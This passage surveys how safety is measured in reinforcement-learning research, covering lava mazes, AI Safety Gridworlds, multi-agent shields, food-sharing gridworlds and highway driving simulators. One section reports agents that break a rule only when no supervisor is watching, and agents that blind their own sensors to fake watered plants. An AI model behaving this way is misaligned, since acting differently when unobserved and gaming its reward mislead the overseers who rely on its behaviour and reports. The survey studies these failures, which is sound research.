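Kenton and colleagues counted a timeout as an acceptable failure and a catastrophe as an unacceptable one, because someone can rescue a robot stuck in a corridor but not one destroyed by lava. The average reward reflects this distinction only weakly, since it equals the share of mazes solved minus the share that end in lava. For example, a hypothetical agent that solves 75% of mazes and dies in 9% averages 0.66, which is higher than the 0.59 averaged by a safer agent that solves 60% and dies in 1%.

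The limit of 50 steps is enough to reach any reachable goal. In a grid of 25 cells, the shortest path to such a goal is at most 24 moves, and a systematic search of every cell takes at most 48. A timeout therefore usually means that the agent is stuck. In the Full version, a plain agent that returns to an earlier cell sees the same picture and makes the same move again, so it repeats the same loop until the episode ends.

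The blocking classifier reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training layouts it also reduced the number of solved mazes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it may have blocked too many safe moves. A false alarm in a narrow corridor can close the only route to the goal, and it will recur each time the agent returns. OATML (2019), a blog post from the Oxford machine-learning group behind the paper, reports that the modifications reduced catastrophes without harming the share of mazes solved, but the paper's results for the classifier contradict this.

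A classifier that blocked every move would have a catastrophe rate of zero but solve no mazes, like a guardrail that forbids all ten arms of the bandit. Whether a real classifier is worth using depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with an unsolved maze. If it prevented three catastrophes per 100 mazes but left ten more mazes unsolved, it would be worth using if one catastrophe were worse than about 3.3 unsolved mazes. Kenton and colleagues expect avoiding catastrophes to matter much more than solving mazes in real applications, which favours the classifier.

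### Lava at the end of a jump

The Oxford group also tried an ensemble of five agents in *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past lava and other hazards. Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. A jump can last about five steps, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air, so it makes the fatal decision well before it dies.

Saunders and colleagues had already defined a catastrophe as *locally avoidable* if the agent can still prevent it just before it happens, and they used only such catastrophes in their experiments. The lava maze also fits this definition, because the agent can always choose not to step into the lava. A classifier that checks each move for immediate danger can work there, but in *CoinRun* it would flag the danger only when the agent was already falling.

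OATML suspects that averaging can even do harm in *CoinRun*, because it can make the agent's choices inconsistent from one step to the next. For example, if one member of the ensemble would jump early and another late, the combined agent might start one plan and finish the other. In a maze, the agent can switch plans at every step without falling.

Disagreement within the ensemble was still useful as a warning. The group used the average and the spread of the five agents' value estimates to predict catastrophes on 1,000 unseen levels, so that a person could potentially step in. After training on only ten levels, the spread improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead or after training on 200 levels. But longer notice is more valuable, since a person who takes over one step before the agent lands on lava can do no more than the agent could.

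### A visible reward and a hidden score

In the lava maze, the reward includes a penalty for the catastrophe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also includes environments whose reward leaves out part of what the designers want. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent sees during training, and a *performance function*, which is hidden from the agent and scores both safety and success at the task. The researchers call an environment a *robustness problem* if the two functions are identical and a *specification problem* if they differ.

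*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes a *lava world* in which an agent trains on one layout and is tested on another, where a bridge across the lava has moved by one cell. The shortest path in training runs beside the lava, and in the test, lava blocks that path. Two deep-learning agents that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C, had average test scores of −72.5 and −78.5, whereas reaching the goal is worth 50 points minus one per step.

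We can't tell from those averages how often the agents died, because some ran straight at the lava while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which loses 100 points over 100 steps. Kenton and colleagues later removed this ambiguity by counting deaths and timeouts separately. They also used many layouts, so their result depended less on one particular change.

The *absent supervisor* environment is a specification problem. A short path to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer path avoids it. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The hidden score deducts the 30 points in both cases, because the designers want the agent to take the longer path whether or not it is supervised.

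Both agents learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. An agent that always did so, and always took the long path under supervision, would have a violation rate of 0% with a supervisor, 100% without one and 50% overall. A tester who supervised 10,000 episodes would see no violations and could conclude that the true rate was close to zero, which is correct only for supervised episodes. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. The agent need not intend to deceive, since it learned in training that the tile is harmless when the supervisor is away.

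Observation can also fail in the opposite direction, when the agent changes what it observes. In another of the gridworlds, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that *looks* watered. Putting a bucket over its head makes every plant look watered, and both agents learned to do this. A failure rate calculated from the agent's observations would be zero while the plants dried out.

The hidden score also measures task performance, so it is not a catastrophe rate either. In an environment where an agent loses 10 points of hidden score for pushing a box into a corner, one that does this and reaches the goal in ten moves scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. An agent that stands still for 100 steps harms nothing and scores −100. Kenton and colleagues' catastrophe rate would rank the idle agent first. Leike and colleagues deliberately accept the opposite ranking because they intend the hidden score to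 represent everything the designer wants.

### Unfamiliar dangers and exact probabilities

Later gridworld studies changed both the hazards and how harm is measured. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021), an agent drives a car along a two-lane road with ditches on both sides. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in a new situation they can also appear on the road. At full speed the car moves three cells per step, but the agent sees only two cells ahead.

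The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards. The training data had no examples of obstacles on the road, so the networks' predictions of how bad it would be to hit one could differ. Policies optimised for the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. Those optimised for the worst of 20 sampled predictions drove more slowly, and they hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. Kenton and colleagues' ensemble also averages, which could hide a danger that only a few of its members predict, as happens with the averaging guardrail in the bandit. Impact speed measures severity, which a count of lava deaths does not. However, a slower car also covers less ground, so part of the fall in collisions may come from meeting fewer obstacles.

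Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, also used a 5 × 5 grid, but with three hazardous cells and moves that don't always go as intended. They calculated each policy's probability of entering a hazard within 60 decisions from the grid's known rules instead of running test episodes, so the test has no sampling error. They repeated training with 100 seeds to capture differences between runs.

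Lin and colleagues' method had a violation probability of zero. It could choose a mode called *Shield*, which keeps the agent in its cell whenever a move would take it into a hazard, but lowers the chance that an intended move succeeds from 70% to 60%. Two rival methods had access to the same mode and still had high violation probabilities, so learning to use it was an achievement. But the zero probability depends on a shield that cannot fail. Lin and colleagues also trained and evaluated every policy on the same fixed layout, so their result doesn't answer the question that Kenton and colleagues asked about unseen mazes.

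### What failing a toy test implies

Leike and colleagues defend their gridworlds as "minimal safety checks". They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. They do not claim that an algorithm that behaves safely in the gridworlds will also do so in complicated settings, and they warn that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

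A hypothetical example illustrates this asymmetry. Suppose ten of 100 algorithms would be safe in realistic use, and nine of those ten pass a toy test, as do 45 of the 90 unsafe ones. Only one of the 46 algorithms that fail is safe (about 2%), compared with nine of the 54 that pass (about 17%). Failing the test therefore cuts the chance that an algorithm is safe to about a fifth of the original 10%, while passing less than doubles it.

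The experiments support the claim that passing a simple test proves little about how an algorithm will do in a harder one. Averaging over an ensemble reduced catastrophes in the maze but not significantly in *CoinRun*, and blocking worked perfectly in *Pong* but not in *Road Runner*. The experiments provide less evidence about what failing a simple test shows, because that would require testing the algorithms that failed in a harder environment.

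The defence assumes that an algorithm which is safe in realistic use will rarely fail the toy test, which is doubtful for robustness problems. Leike and colleagues allowed only one training layout in lava world because training on many variants would have made the test too easy. But a developer who can generate 10,000 layouts has no reason to train on only one, and the same algorithm might perform well after training on more. Gridworlds can also be difficult for deep-learning agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Both agents they tested explored by making random moves and needed a good deal of tuning just to earn the visible reward.

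A different objection to the specification problems is that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it never sees. Leike and colleagues reply that people will also write incomplete reward functions in practice. An algorithm could handle this, they say, by asking for human feedback, for example. They admit that their two agents were bound to do badly, since neither had a way to handle incomplete rewards.

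That makes the failures unsurprising, but also more likely to carry over to larger systems. An agent that learns to cross lava safely earns more reward, so better training tends to correct a robustness failure. But in the absent supervisor environment, the shortcut earns more reward whenever the supervisor is absent, and a more capable agent trained on the same reward would have just as much incentive to take it.

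## Gridworlds with several agents

In the lava mazes, only the agent's own moves could kill it. When several agents share a grid, two moves that are harmless separately can together cause a crash, and one agent can run into another that is standing still. A team's catastrophe rate therefore depends on whether the unit counted is the agent, the pair of agents or the episode.

### Moves that are dangerous only together

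*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) distinguishes individual safety from joint safety. For a Mars rover, steep ground is individually unsafe wherever the other rovers are. Two rovers on level ground are individually safe but jointly unsafe if they are too close together, so even a rover that knows the ground perfectly has to predict where the others will go. The paper uses continuous spaces, but the same distinction applies to grids.

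*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a nearly minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Neither agent can tell whether 1 is safe without knowing the other's choice. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. This rules out the two safe combinations in which only one agent chooses 1, even though one of them may be best for the team.

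An agent can also be harmed by what another agent does. In *Pressure Plate*, which Adalat and colleagues use as a test environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Under the safety rule, a runner that is in or beyond a doorway and has not reached the goal must always be able to get back. If a holder walks off its plate, the runner breaks the rule without having made a mistake. Papers that report a rate per agent should therefore state whether it counts the agents that suffer harm or the agents that cause it.

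### Crashes per agent, per pair and per episode

Suppose 20 agents share a grid and each independently has a 1% chance of crashing in an episode. The chance that at least one crashes is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

To keep the share of episodes with a crash at 1%, each agent's own chance would have to be about 0.05%.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because a collision between agents involves at least two of them. If each of the 20 agents has a 1% chance of crashing, an average of 0.2 agents crash per episode, however the crashes are related. The share of episodes with a crash depends on how those crashes are grouped:

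| How the agents crash | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|
| All 20 at once | 1% |
| In pairs, never more than one pair per episode | 10% |
| Independently | 18% |
| Alone (into a wall, say), never more than one per episode | 20% |

A crash rate of 1% per agent is thus compatible with crashes in anywhere from 1% to 20% of episodes. Crashes can cluster for other reasons too. Researchers often give every agent a copy of the same network, so a situation that leads one agent to make a mistake may do the same to its neighbours. A crash can also block a corridor and cause the next one. If the agents are still learning, each one changes the conditions the others face, so behaviour that was safe beside a cautious agent can become dangerous when that agent starts to take more risks.

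The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, four form six, and 20 form 190. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of colliding, the share of episodes with a collision is 0.1% for two agents, 0.6% for four and 17% for 20. A collision rate per pair is therefore more useful than a rate per episode for comparing teams of different sizes, though it gives two agents at opposite ends of a large map the same weight as two in the same corridor, which are more exposed to collisions.

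The more useful rate depends on who will use it. The owner of one robot in a shared warehouse would want the rate per agent, but a manager who has to stop the whole warehouse after any crash would want the rate per episode.

### Shields on four maps

One way to prevent joint accidents is a *shield*, a filter that checks the agents' chosen actions and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. Designers compute a shield from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. Saunders and colleagues' blocker did something similar for a single agent, but it learned from examples and could miss a danger.

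*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to agents that learn together. The model can be coarse. To prevent collisions in a corridor, for example, it has to include only the distance between the two agents and how each joint move changes it. A computer then finds the situations from which the shield can keep the agents safe forever, whatever the environment does. During training and testing, the shield allows every joint action that leads to one of these situations. It replaces any other joint action with one that does, changing as few agents' actions as possible, and gives a small penalty to each agent whose action it changed.

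If a blue agent in cell 3 of a corridor stays and an orange agent in cell 4 moves left, the shield makes orange stay and penalises it, which is fair. If they move towards each other, the shield can send blue back to cell 2 and let orange advance, or do the reverse. Either way, the shield changes one agent's action and penalises only that agent, although both caused the problem. The principle of fewest changes therefore doesn't determine which agent it penalises.

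ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the shield on four grid maps, each with two agents that had to reach separate targets. An agent gained 100 points at its target and lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for colliding with the other agent. The reward function did not distinguish between the agent that moved and one already waiting at its target.

The simplest baseline was *independent Q-learning*, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent. In *CQ-learning*, agents also act independently most of the time, but they take each other into account where they have detected conflicts. Each method had ten runs, each with 1,000 training episodes followed by ten test episodes. The agents still explored 5% of the time during testing. The table gives average collisions per ten test episodes and average steps per episode.

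| Map | Collisions, independent | Collisions, CQ | Collisions, CQ with shield | Steps, CQ | Steps, CQ with shield | Fewest possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 20.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Pentagon | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 10 |
| MIT | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 18 |
| SUNY | 72.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 10 |

The paper labels the collision figures as averages over the ten test episodes, but they fit the reported rewards only if they are totals. On the SUNY map, 72.6 collisions in one episode would reduce each agent's reward by 2,178 points, yet the average reward was −160. With 7.26 collisions per episode, an agent that reached its target in 35 steps would score about 100 − 35 − 218 = −153, which is close to the reported average. CQ-learning without a shield therefore had between two and nine collisions per 100 test episodes, depending on the map.

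There were no collisions with the shield. On the Pentagon map, however, even unshielded CQ-learning had only two collisions in 100 episodes, so those counts are weak evidence that the shield helped. The proof that a correctly built shield blocks every forbidden joint action is better evidence, but it depends on the coarse model correctly identifying which moves lead to collisions.

On three of the four maps, the shielded agents earned more reward and took fewer steps than the unshielded ones. Raising the penalty for collisions worked much less well than shielding. Independent learners still collided and took longer to reach their targets, and on the MIT and SUNY maps they learned to give up on the targets to avoid the penalty.

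### From two agents to four

A single shield is hard to compute because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and 20 have about 95 trillion. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a single shield for more than two agents on their maps, so they divided each map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells and gave every block its own shield. An agent can cross a border only when the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it waits. This also gave zero collisions, but waiting at borders can delay agents. On the MIT map, the average reward was 38 with the separate shields and 74 with the single one.

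They also tested the separate shields with four agents in a normally continuous simulator, restricting positions to multiples of 0.1. The agents trained for 20,000 episodes in each of two arrangements of starting points and targets. Without shields, they had about 207 collisions in the arrangement called *cross* and 14,419 in the one called *antipodal*, or 0.01 and 0.72 per episode. The learning algorithm and the number of agents were the same in both, so the arrangement alone changed the rate by a factor of 70. With shields, the agents had no collisions in either arrangement. The unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones in the antipodal arrangement, but the penalty for a collision there was only one point.

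Separate shields bring back the problem of the two agents that choose between 0 and 1. Each shield must ensure safety no matter what the agents outside it do, so it may forbid joint moves that are safe and useful. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) lets agents rely on guarantees from other agents. Adalat and colleagues describe the method as putting the agents in a fixed order, where each may rely only on those before it.

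Adalat and colleagues remove the order. Their *contract* contains one promise per agent, and a computer checks all the promises together. The computer starts with every possible situation and repeatedly deletes any from which no set of individual permissions would keep the team within those that remain. If the team's starting situation remains at the end, the agents can follow their own permissions without communicating, because every combination of permitted actions is safe. In *Pressure Plate*, each holder promises to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through the doors. Without these promises, the shield has to keep the runner away from the doors.

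When several contracts pass the check, a bandit algorithm picks one for each block of training episodes. Each arm is a contract that passed, and the payoff is the team's reward. Every arm is safe to try, unlike those of the exploding bandit, because the check comes before any learning.

Adalat and colleagues plot rewards for six cooperative benchmarks but no safe rate, because the proof covers every possible episode. A count of violations would add little if the model matches the environment, but it could reveal a programming error or a mismatch between the model and the simulator, both of which the proof assumes are absent.

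### Two safe rates in continuous worlds

Many recent studies of safe teams use continuous worlds instead of grids, and their headline percentages measure different things. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones and vehicles with laser sensors. It reports a *safe rate*, the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run, and a *success rate*, the share that also reach their goals.

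A learned policy sets short-term targets for each agent, and a fixed controller adjusts the agent's movements to keep a safe distance. On the *LidarSpread* task, the safe rate was 99.8% and the success rate 87%. With the same controller but no learned targets, the safe rate was 97.6%, but the success rate fell to 49% because agents got stuck or took poor routes. A simple program that steered straight for the goal had a safe rate of 32%. Measuring only the safe rate would capture the value of the controller but miss most of the benefit of learning to coordinate.

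The mathematical guarantee for this controller assumes continuous time, but the simulator advances in steps. Each agent also considers only its nearest neighbours and sees only part of its surroundings. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations, under 2% during training, to these differences. The lowest final safe rate was 98.6% per agent, in a task with bicycle-like vehicles. In a team of 21 agents with that rate, the share of episodes with at least one unsafe agent could be between 1.4% and 30%.

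Guo and colleagues trained with three agents and then tested on some tasks with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size. With 21 agents, each has 20 others to avoid instead of two, so its risk of hitting another would be about ten times as high if the risk per pair stayed constant. They report that safe rates remained almost perfect, which is stronger evidence for the controller than the results with three agents.

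*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) also uses a continuous world, but it counts a run as a success if all agents reach their goals, even if some collide on the way. Its method succeeded in 100% of runs with three agents, with an average of 2.06 collisions per run. A rival method succeeded in 96% of runs, with more than ten collisions per run.

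The two definitions can give very different results for the same behaviour. If all three agents in a test always arrive, but two of them collide once in every run, Du and colleagues would report a success rate of 100%. Guo and colleagues would report 33%, because only one agent in three stays safe. The violation rate per episode would be 100%.

Du and colleagues set a limit of one collision per agent per run. The 2.06 collisions for the team of three must be a team total, because the figure for the team of nine is 7.00 and they say that team met the limit. Dividing by the number of agents gives 0.69 collisions per agent for the team of three and 0.78 for the team of nine. But all nine agents reached their goals in only 3% of runs. As a team grows, it becomes harder for every agent to arrive, just as it becomes harder for every agent to avoid crashing. If the nine agents arrived independently,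 each would have reached its goal in about 68% of runs.

The policy trained with three agents also ran with 96, in a larger world and with twice as many steps per run. More than 90% of runs succeeded, with fewer than five collisions per agent. Five per agent would be 480 for the team, or 240 separate collisions if both agents record each one. That is a good result for a policy trained with only two other agents, but the typical run would not be considered safe if the agents were cars.

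### Starving a neighbour without touching it

A collision count can also leave out the harm entirely. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) extends the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues with environments in which agents need food and water, use up resources and compete for them. The map has 5 × 5 usable cells, and a test episode lasts 400 steps. Most of the environments concern a single agent's needs and prepare for *Food Sharing*, which has two agents.

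In *Food Homeostasis*, an agent loses points if it has eaten too little or too much. In *Food Sustainability*, food grows back, but more slowly when little is left and not at all once it is gone. *Food Sharing* has one food tile that never runs out, but only one agent can eat at a time. Agents gain points for eating and for letting the other eat, and lose points for hunger and for moving.

Three more environments serve as comparisons. *Food Unbounded* rewards eating, *Danger Tiles* adds cells that cause injury, and *Predators* replaces those cells with creatures that wander at random. Pihlakas trained deep Q-networks from scratch in 100 trials per environment and tested them on new layouts. The table compares the best of three network designs with an agent that moves at random, a hand-written program, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. GPT-4o-mini had only one trial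 per environment.

| Environment | Random moves | Deep Q-network | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Danger Tiles | −1.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Predators | −3.8 | 19.2 | −67.3 | 18.2 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Food Sharing | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

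The deep Q-networks scored almost as much with danger tiles as without them, so they cannot have lost much to injuries. They would have had an excellent score on a test that measured only injuries, like the death counts in the lava mazes. But in *Food Homeostasis* they did no better than random moves, while the hand-written program scored much higher.

A moving hazard can be much harder to handle, as the *Predators* results show. With PPO, another learning algorithm, the design that did best with danger tiles averaged 10.1 there but −39.8 with predators, far below the score for random moves. A predator that steps on an agent stays there until the agent moves away, so an agent that stands still to eat can keep losing points.

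In *Food Sharing*, an agent that sits on the food tile for the whole episode starves its neighbour without any collision. A collision shield that forbade two agents in one cell could make this worse, because it would keep the hungry agent off the tile for as long as the other stayed there, and the episode would still count as perfectly safe.

The cooperation score doesn't fully solve this either. An agent earns it whenever the *other* agent eats. If one agent keeps the tile to itself, the starving one earns the cooperation points, and the team's total cooperation score is the same as if they had taken turns. Only the hunger penalty distinguishes the two cases. Pihlakas also averages the two agents' scores, so a pair that scores 60 and −100 gets the same result as a pair that scores −20 each. Also reporting the worse-off agent's score would show the difference.

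The only score in *Food Sustainability* is for food eaten, and random moves did best. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find the food, which gives the food time to spread across the map. The agent therefore gets a good sustainability score because it is bad at finding food. Counting the episodes in which the food died out would measure the harm more directly.

Pihlakas also saw cases where deep Q-networks performed notably well in 95% of trials but failed badly in 5%, which is another reason to train with many seeds.

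### Scores on a familiar layout

Pihlakas repeated the experiments with the same layout in training and testing. The best deep Q-network's score in *Food Sharing* rose from −81.8 to −5.5. In one design, PPO agents with separate networks improved from −89.8 to −3.6. Agents that shared a network in that design reached only −43.9, perhaps because they tend to do the same thing, which makes it harder to take turns. Much of what these agents had learned about sharing was apparently specific to one map.

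The same caution applies to *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). Its *Lavaland* environment is a 10 × 12 grid with dirt corridors, grass and a goal. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to follow the corridors, then placed lava at three points on them. A program standing in for a human overseer can replace the agent's move with a random safe one, but only if the agent asks for help while the program is monitoring it. As the agent learned when to ask and the program learned when to monitor, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations.

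Overman and Bayati measured the rate over 50 runs at each checkpoint, and 50 runs without a violation are consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% of runs. The runs also used the same layout on which the agent and the overseer had learned to cooperate. Both store their decisions in a table with separate entries for each cell, so the measured rate of zero shows that they learned to intervene around these three patches of lava, and they would have to learn again if the lava moved.

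## Collision rates in highway driving simulators

Unlike a gridworld agent, which can stop before the next cell, a car at speed needs time and room to stop, so its driver can make a crash unavoidable well before it happens. Most studies of simulated highway driving report safety as a collision rate. They differ in what they count as a failure and in how badly the other cars behave, and both strongly affect the result.

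### A small simulated highway

Many of these studies use *highway-env*, free software that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. It simulates traffic in two dimensions, seen from above. The standard environment, *highway-v0*, is a four-lane highway. Others include an entry ramp (*merge-v0*), a crossing (*intersection-v0*) and a curved track (*racetrack-v0*). The agent drives one car, called the *ego vehicle*. The other cars follow fixed rules for keeping their distance from the car ahead and changing lanes when that lets them go faster.

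The simulator's rules are crude in places. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that the other cars at the intersection can get stuck, crash into one another and block the road. Even an expert can't complete every left turn there, so the simulator causes some of the failures.

With discrete control, the agent picks one of five commands at each step: speed up, slow down, carry on, move one lane left or move one lane right. The software works out the steering. With continuous control, the agent sets the acceleration and steering angle itself, which gives it many more ways to drive off the road.

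The agent usually receives a list of positions and speeds for its own car and a fixed number of neighbours. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the list leaves out any nearby vehicles beyond that number, and that an ordinary neural network may choose a different action if the same vehicles are listed in another order. Either problem could cause crashes that have little to do with how cautious the agent is.

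The standard reward increases with speed and includes a penalty for collisions. A crash also ends the episode, which otherwise runs to a time limit (40 seconds by default on *highway-v0*), so the agent loses any reward it would have earned in the remaining time. This loss shrinks as the time limit approaches, and it is a weak deterrent on its own. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) removed the collision penalty and rewarded only speed, and their agents drove aggressively and crashed often.

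### What counts as a failure

The usual argument for the collision rate is that it counts the failure itself. For this reason, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses it as the main measure and supplements it with measures of closeness to other vehicles. Unlike closeness, a collision is a yes-or-no event, so counting collisions doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold.

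Collisions become rare as agents improve, so comparing safer agents takes more test episodes. Distinguishing a 10% collision rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 episodes per agent, but distinguishing 0.34% from 0.68% takes about 7,000. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Tomashevskiy built a safety mechanism that reacts to closeness because near misses, unlike collisions, happen often enough in short simulations to show a change in behaviour.

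Other studies use a different simulator or a different measure. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, count collisions in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator with more realistic vehicle physics. Zhu, Meger and Dudek count every episode that ends early, and Gelo and colleagues count near misses.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Unit | Traffic |
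|---|---|---|---|
| Tomashevskiy | Collision | Not stated | highway-env, with conditions that change between episodes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side | Episode (up to 500 steps on the highway) | highway-env, with more cars and a higher speed limit than usual |
| Gelo and colleagues | Coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle | Episode | highway-env |
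| Yan and colleagues | Collision | Episode (up to 40 seconds) | CARLA, with and without forced lane changes |

The threshold of 0.2 units is probably a normalised distance, since the agent's inputs are also normalised. It can hardly be in metres, because two cars whose centres were 20 cm apart would already overlap.

Gelo and colleagues trained their agents offline, on 5,000 recorded episodes with no further driving. An automatic evaluator cut each recording at the first near miss. To identify which earlier actions had led to it, they trained a neural network to predict, from the drive so far, whether the episode would end in a violation. Each step's cost was the rise in this predicted probability. For example, if the probability rose from 10% to 60% when the car changed lanes, the lane change was given a cost of 0.5.

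The paper reports that this cut violation rates about fivefold, on the highway and in a robot arm task where a violation meant entering a spherical hazard region. For each method, the researchers tried five cost budgets, trained three policies with each, and tested the policy with the fewest violations. This treats the methods equally, but a typical training run would probably do worse. They found no statistically significant loss of reward (p = 0.35), but with about five seeds per method, the test could reliably detect only a large loss.

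Under the strictest budget, the car kept far from other vehicles and then left the highway. A car off the highway has no near misses, so Gelo and colleagues' measure counts this as safe driving, but Zhu and colleagues' rule would count it as a failure even if the car touched nothing.

### Two safety layers on four roads

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports some of the largest reductions in collisions on highway-env. Its method adds a safety layer to an ordinary learned policy. The layer uses the first moments of an episode to estimate traffic conditions, such as traffic density and how aggressively others drive. It also forecasts the conditions of later episodes from the episodes so far.

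Next it predicts the car's *clearance* over at least ten steps. Clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. The prediction is deliberately low, so the real clearance should rarely fall below it. The layer tests possible manoeuvres in a simple model of the car, rejects those that leave too little clearance, and picks the remaining one that makes the best and smoothest progress. If it rejects them all, the car does something cautious, such as braking in its lane.

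The collision rates below are averages over two learning algorithms and five settings for how often traffic conditions change.

| Road | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| *merge-v0* | 14.76% | 1.88% |
| *highway-v0* | 11.76% | 0.34% |
| *intersection-v0* | 6.18% | 0.49% |
| *racetrack-v0* | 7.94% | 0.35% |

The first two rows may be swapped. Tomashevskiy also lists the *merge-v0* results for each setting, and those average 11.76% without the layer and 0.34% with it, the same figures given for *highway-v0*. *Merge-v0* was the main test, and the other roads were meant to show whether the layer works elsewhere. If the rows are swapped, the layer cut collisions by 97% on the main road and 87% on the unfamiliar highway, so it transferred less well than the rows suggest, though the reduction was still large.

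The precision of these figures is also doubtful. At one setting, the collision rate with the layer was 0.20%, with a standard deviation of 0.002 percentage points across three seeds. With 10,000 test episodes per seed, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.045 points. Reducing that to 0.002 would take about five million episodes per seed. The standard deviations may be in a different unit from the rates. Tomashevskiy doesn't report the number of test episodes, and labels the detailed results a training summary, so they may include driving by agents that were still learning.

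Collision rates can depend heavily on traffic conditions. On *merge-v0*, agents without the layer had a collision rate of about 5.5% when conditions never changed and about 18% when conditions had a 50% chance of changing after each episode. With the layer, the rate stayed below 1% at every setting.

There is a theorem behind the layer, but it doesn't explain rates this low. Suppose the estimate of traffic conditions is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, and the real clearance falls below the pessimistic prediction with probability at most $q$ at each step. Then the chance that the car keeps its safety margin for the next $n$ steps is at least

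$$1 - \alpha - nq.$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 5\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $n = 10$, the car could lose its margin in up to 15% of ten-step stretches. Over a 40-step drive, the bound adds up to 60%. The theorem is compatible with the measured rate because losing the margin is much more common than crashing, but the evidence for a rate below 1% comes from the simulations.

The other method, in *From Cumulative Constraints*, turns a cost budget for the whole episode into a limit for each step. If $B$ is the budget, $C_t$ the cost so far and $T$ the number of steps in the episode, the limit at step $t$ is roughly

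$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. The cost measures how close the car is to other vehicles. If the policy's chosen action would cost more than the limit, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

Tomashevskiy describes this shield as becoming stricter as the car uses up its budget, but the formula implies the opposite as long as the shield works. An action can pass only if its cost is no more than the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps, so the limit per step never shrinks. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car uses 0.05 per step, it has 7.5 left after 50 steps, which raises the limit to 0.15. After 90 steps, the limit is 0.55. Only the traffic factor $g_t$ can make the shield stricter, unless the shield has failed to find an action within the limit.

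Averaged over the same four roads, this shield reduced the collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. On *merge-v0* in the most changeable traffic, the rate fell only from 2.54% to 1.98%, because the unshielded agent was unusually safe there. Its collision rate in the next most changeable traffic was 19.92%. Tomashevskiy reports the same ± values for collision rates, closeness scores and distances, and they can hardly be the real spreads of all three. So the odd result on *merge-v0* may be a real effect, noise or a mistake in the table.

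### When another car cuts in

Yan and colleagues report no collisions in ordinary three-lane traffic. In a harder test, where neighbouring cars sometimes made forced lane changes, the same method had a collision rate of 13.4%.

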